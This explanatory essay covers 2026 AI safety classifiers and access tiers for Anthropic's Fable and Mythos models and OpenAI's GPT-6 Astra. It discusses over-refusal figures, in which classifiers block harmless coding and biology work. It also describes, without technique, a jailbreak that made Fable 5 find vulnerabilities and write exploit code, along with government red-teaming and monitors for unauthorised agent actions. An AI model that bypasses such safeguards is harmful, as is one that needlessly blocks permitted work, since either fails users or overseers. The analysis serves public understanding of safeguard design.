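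A hidden safeguard makes it harder for an attacker to tell which of his prompts failed, because he sees no notice. But an honest user sees no notice either, so she may mistake a deliberately limited answer for the best the model can do, and she has no reason to report a false alarm.

### Why Anthropic suspended both models

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

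The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

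Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only requests in what it calls a *safety margin*, the many probably harmless requests that its classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. It had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in the margin gives an attacker very little. A larger margin also makes such jailbreaks easier to find, because the classifiers block more harmless requests. The number of known bypasses is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

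With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can get hold of it

The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first.

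This account comes from Anthropic, whose product was suspended and which had an interest in calling the bypass minor. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic complained at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, who said when the controls ended that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but his statement doesn't settle how serious the bypass was.

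The response had clear drawbacks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The suspension also cut off the Glasswing defenders, even though their version already allowed the work that the bypass made possible. In September, Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, but not write exploits. This change permitted most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a special technique to obtain in June.

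### How many harmless requests the classifiers stop

Users immediately complained about false alarms. Interconnects reported that they were already sharing examples of the cyber and biology filters. It said the filters appeared quite sensitive and could be frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was acting consistently. Anthropic had predicted this, and has loosened the safeguards several times since. The table draws on its announcements and, for November, on Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

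| Date in 2026 | Change | Main work still sent to a weaker model | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Offensive security, finding vulnerabilities, most biology and chemistry | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | The same | More false alarms in routine coding |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | In biology: virology, toxicology, molecular design | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
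| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Penetration testing, exploits, scanning compiled programs, biology research | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Penetration testing, exploits, most biology research | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

(Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.)

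None of these figures is a false positive rate. The 5% counts every session with a fallback, whether or not the classifier was right. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers blocked, because a session may contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests with equal and independent chances of a flag, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of requests, or five times the earlier rate. The 5% is also an average across users whom the classifier affects very differently. Most never ask about exploits or viruses, but a virologist could have triggered it nearly every time she used Fable for work.

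If the later improvements compound, two cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cyber interventions, and cuts of 85% and 40% would leave 9% of the biology ones. These totals are rough because Anthropic measured the cuts on different products and in different ways. The overall cut of 55% in November suggests that cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, if few blocks concerned anything other than cybersecurity or biology (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

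A classifier can block less because it has become more accurate or because its developer has changed the rules, and the September figure reflects both. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, but says this is partly because finding vulnerabilities is now allowed. Security researchers benefit either way, but only part of the reduction comes from better accuracy.

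The same announcement reports that Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. A weaker model had taken over some of Fable's tasks. The November versions were much closer on a test of scientific research, at 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. These tests don't reflect the mix of work that people do, but they show that safeguards can reduce the model's ability even for programmers who don't want to attack anything.

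### Biologists and the cost of a broad block

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. Since August, Fable has been able to help with much more everyday biology, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying for a course.

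Professional research is harder to separate from misuse. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. A request for help with either could look much like one from someone who wanted the poison or the pathogen. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and still sends most such requests to Opus 5.

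OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause some researchers a lot of difficulty, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service. These institutions need a service agreement with OpenAI, which also considers their biosafety and security controls. A university laboratory might meet these conditions, but a scientist working alone probably couldn't.

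### Who can get the less restricted version

Anthropic has two verification programmes. The Cyber Verification Program originally reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for organisations securing systems they were authorised to protect. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would extend the programme to Mythos. Meanwhile, SecurityWeek reported that access through Project Glasswing would focus on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved researchers access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional biology and keeps the other safeguards on.

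At first, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By 9 November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic was inviting organisations in both fields to apply through the expanded programmes. Applying doesn't guarantee access, and Anthropic doesn't say in these announcements how many applicants it rejects or how long it takes to decide.

### GPT-6 Astra and its three settings

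OpenAI sells Astra under one name but varies its limits by account. Most people get the standard safeguards, in which activation classifiers and a reasoning monitor back up the model's refusals. For accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitors draw on more of the user's activity. Approved defenders get a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI announced this on 1 September, only a small group of testers could use the strongest cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

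With the less restricted Daybreak Blue access, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI doesn't report the public version's scores on these tests, so the results don't show how much of this ability the safeguards remove.

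On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals, so a classifier may still catch some of the 8.5%.

OpenAI hasn't published a rate of wrongful refusals for these cyber safeguards either. It warns that they may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no direct connection to security. Some interruptions are unrelated to the user's intentions, because a separate monitor checks whether the model is taking unauthorised actions. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then be asked to review the action before the task continues. In the API, the task just stops, which is worse for a company that has left an agent running overnight.

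OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. In SecureBio's test, however, Astra left more harmless biology requests unanswered than Sol did. These results can both be true because OpenAI based its claim on a range of difficult requests, while SecureBio tested one sensitive subject with all the safeguards running. SecureBio's result is more relevant to biologists.

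### What government institutes found

Two government institutes tested Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, had only a brief period for testing before the launch, but it made progress towards a universal jailbreak on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic's public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The institute's result is more informative, because in 2025 the institute broke safeguards on OpenAI's models that held up against other testers.

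The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the suspension. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no success rate or number of hours to support this, and the centre belongs to the department whose secretary approved the model's return. Still, the centre's verdict suggests that the earlier safeguards weren't obviously broken when the government intervened.

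For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from Gray Swan. It reported no "critical-severity" jailbreak, but that doesn't rule out a universal one. If Anthropic used something like its proposed scale, a jailbreak that worked on many tasks could still be rated below critical because it was hard to find or took great skill to use.

The UK institute tested the model again before the November release, as did METR and another outside organisation, Frontier Design. But Help Net Security describes these as tests of the underlying model, in a passage about whether it behaves unsafely of its own accord, so they may reveal little about how well Fable's classifiers resist attack. Anthropic says those classifiers are as robust as before despite blocking less than half as often, and an independent test would be valuable. In its September posts about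 Astra, OpenAI mentions outside red-teaming but doesn't name a government institute.

### Defenders, attackers and the companies in between

OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers do. Some evidence suggests that they can. In a statement that Help Net Security reproduced, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery results in scans of Firefox. Anthropic cites an unnamed security firm, which found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

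Such benefits depend on how many defenders get access. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks says that a capability held by only 200 organisations, about the size of Project Glasswing at the time, barely helps the industry. He welcomed Fable 5 because everyone could use it on their own code. But Fable 5's classifiers blocked much of that work, so his argument fits Fable 5.1 far better. His argument also counts against limiting the strongest tools to a small programme.

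Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the related objection that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, and that this access has become a competitive advantage in the security business. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need help as much as a bank does, but will find it harder to prove that it meets strict security requirements. Wider access through Fable reduces this problem for defenders who want to find flaws, but not for those who want to do penetration testing.

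The arrangement also depends heavily on the classifiers, because Fable is the same model as Mythos. Someone who gets past them reaches abilities that Anthropic otherwise gives only to vetted organisations. Training a separate public model without those abilities would avoid this, if anyone could do it without making the model worse at ordinary programming and biology. Nothing in the published tests suggests that this would be easy, since finding a flaw and fixing it require much of the same knowledge.

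Identity checks also have weaknesses. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in June, and it says distillers use thousands of fake accounts. Someone OpenAI moves to its stricter setting can try to open a new account. Checks on organisations should be harder to get around, because an applicant has to show what it does and which systems it protects. But they can't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen password, and fewer safeguards then remain to stop the misuse.

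The arrangement seems clearly better for the public than keeping the whole model private, since most sessions never touch a restricted subject. The case is less certain for security work, where a classifier has to tell apart people who may type exactly the same request. For some security users, Anthropic also offers Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.2 to scan code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. They get the model's findings but can't ask it for anything they like. An attacker could still submit someone else's code, but would have to turn the reported flaws into an attack without Mythos's help.
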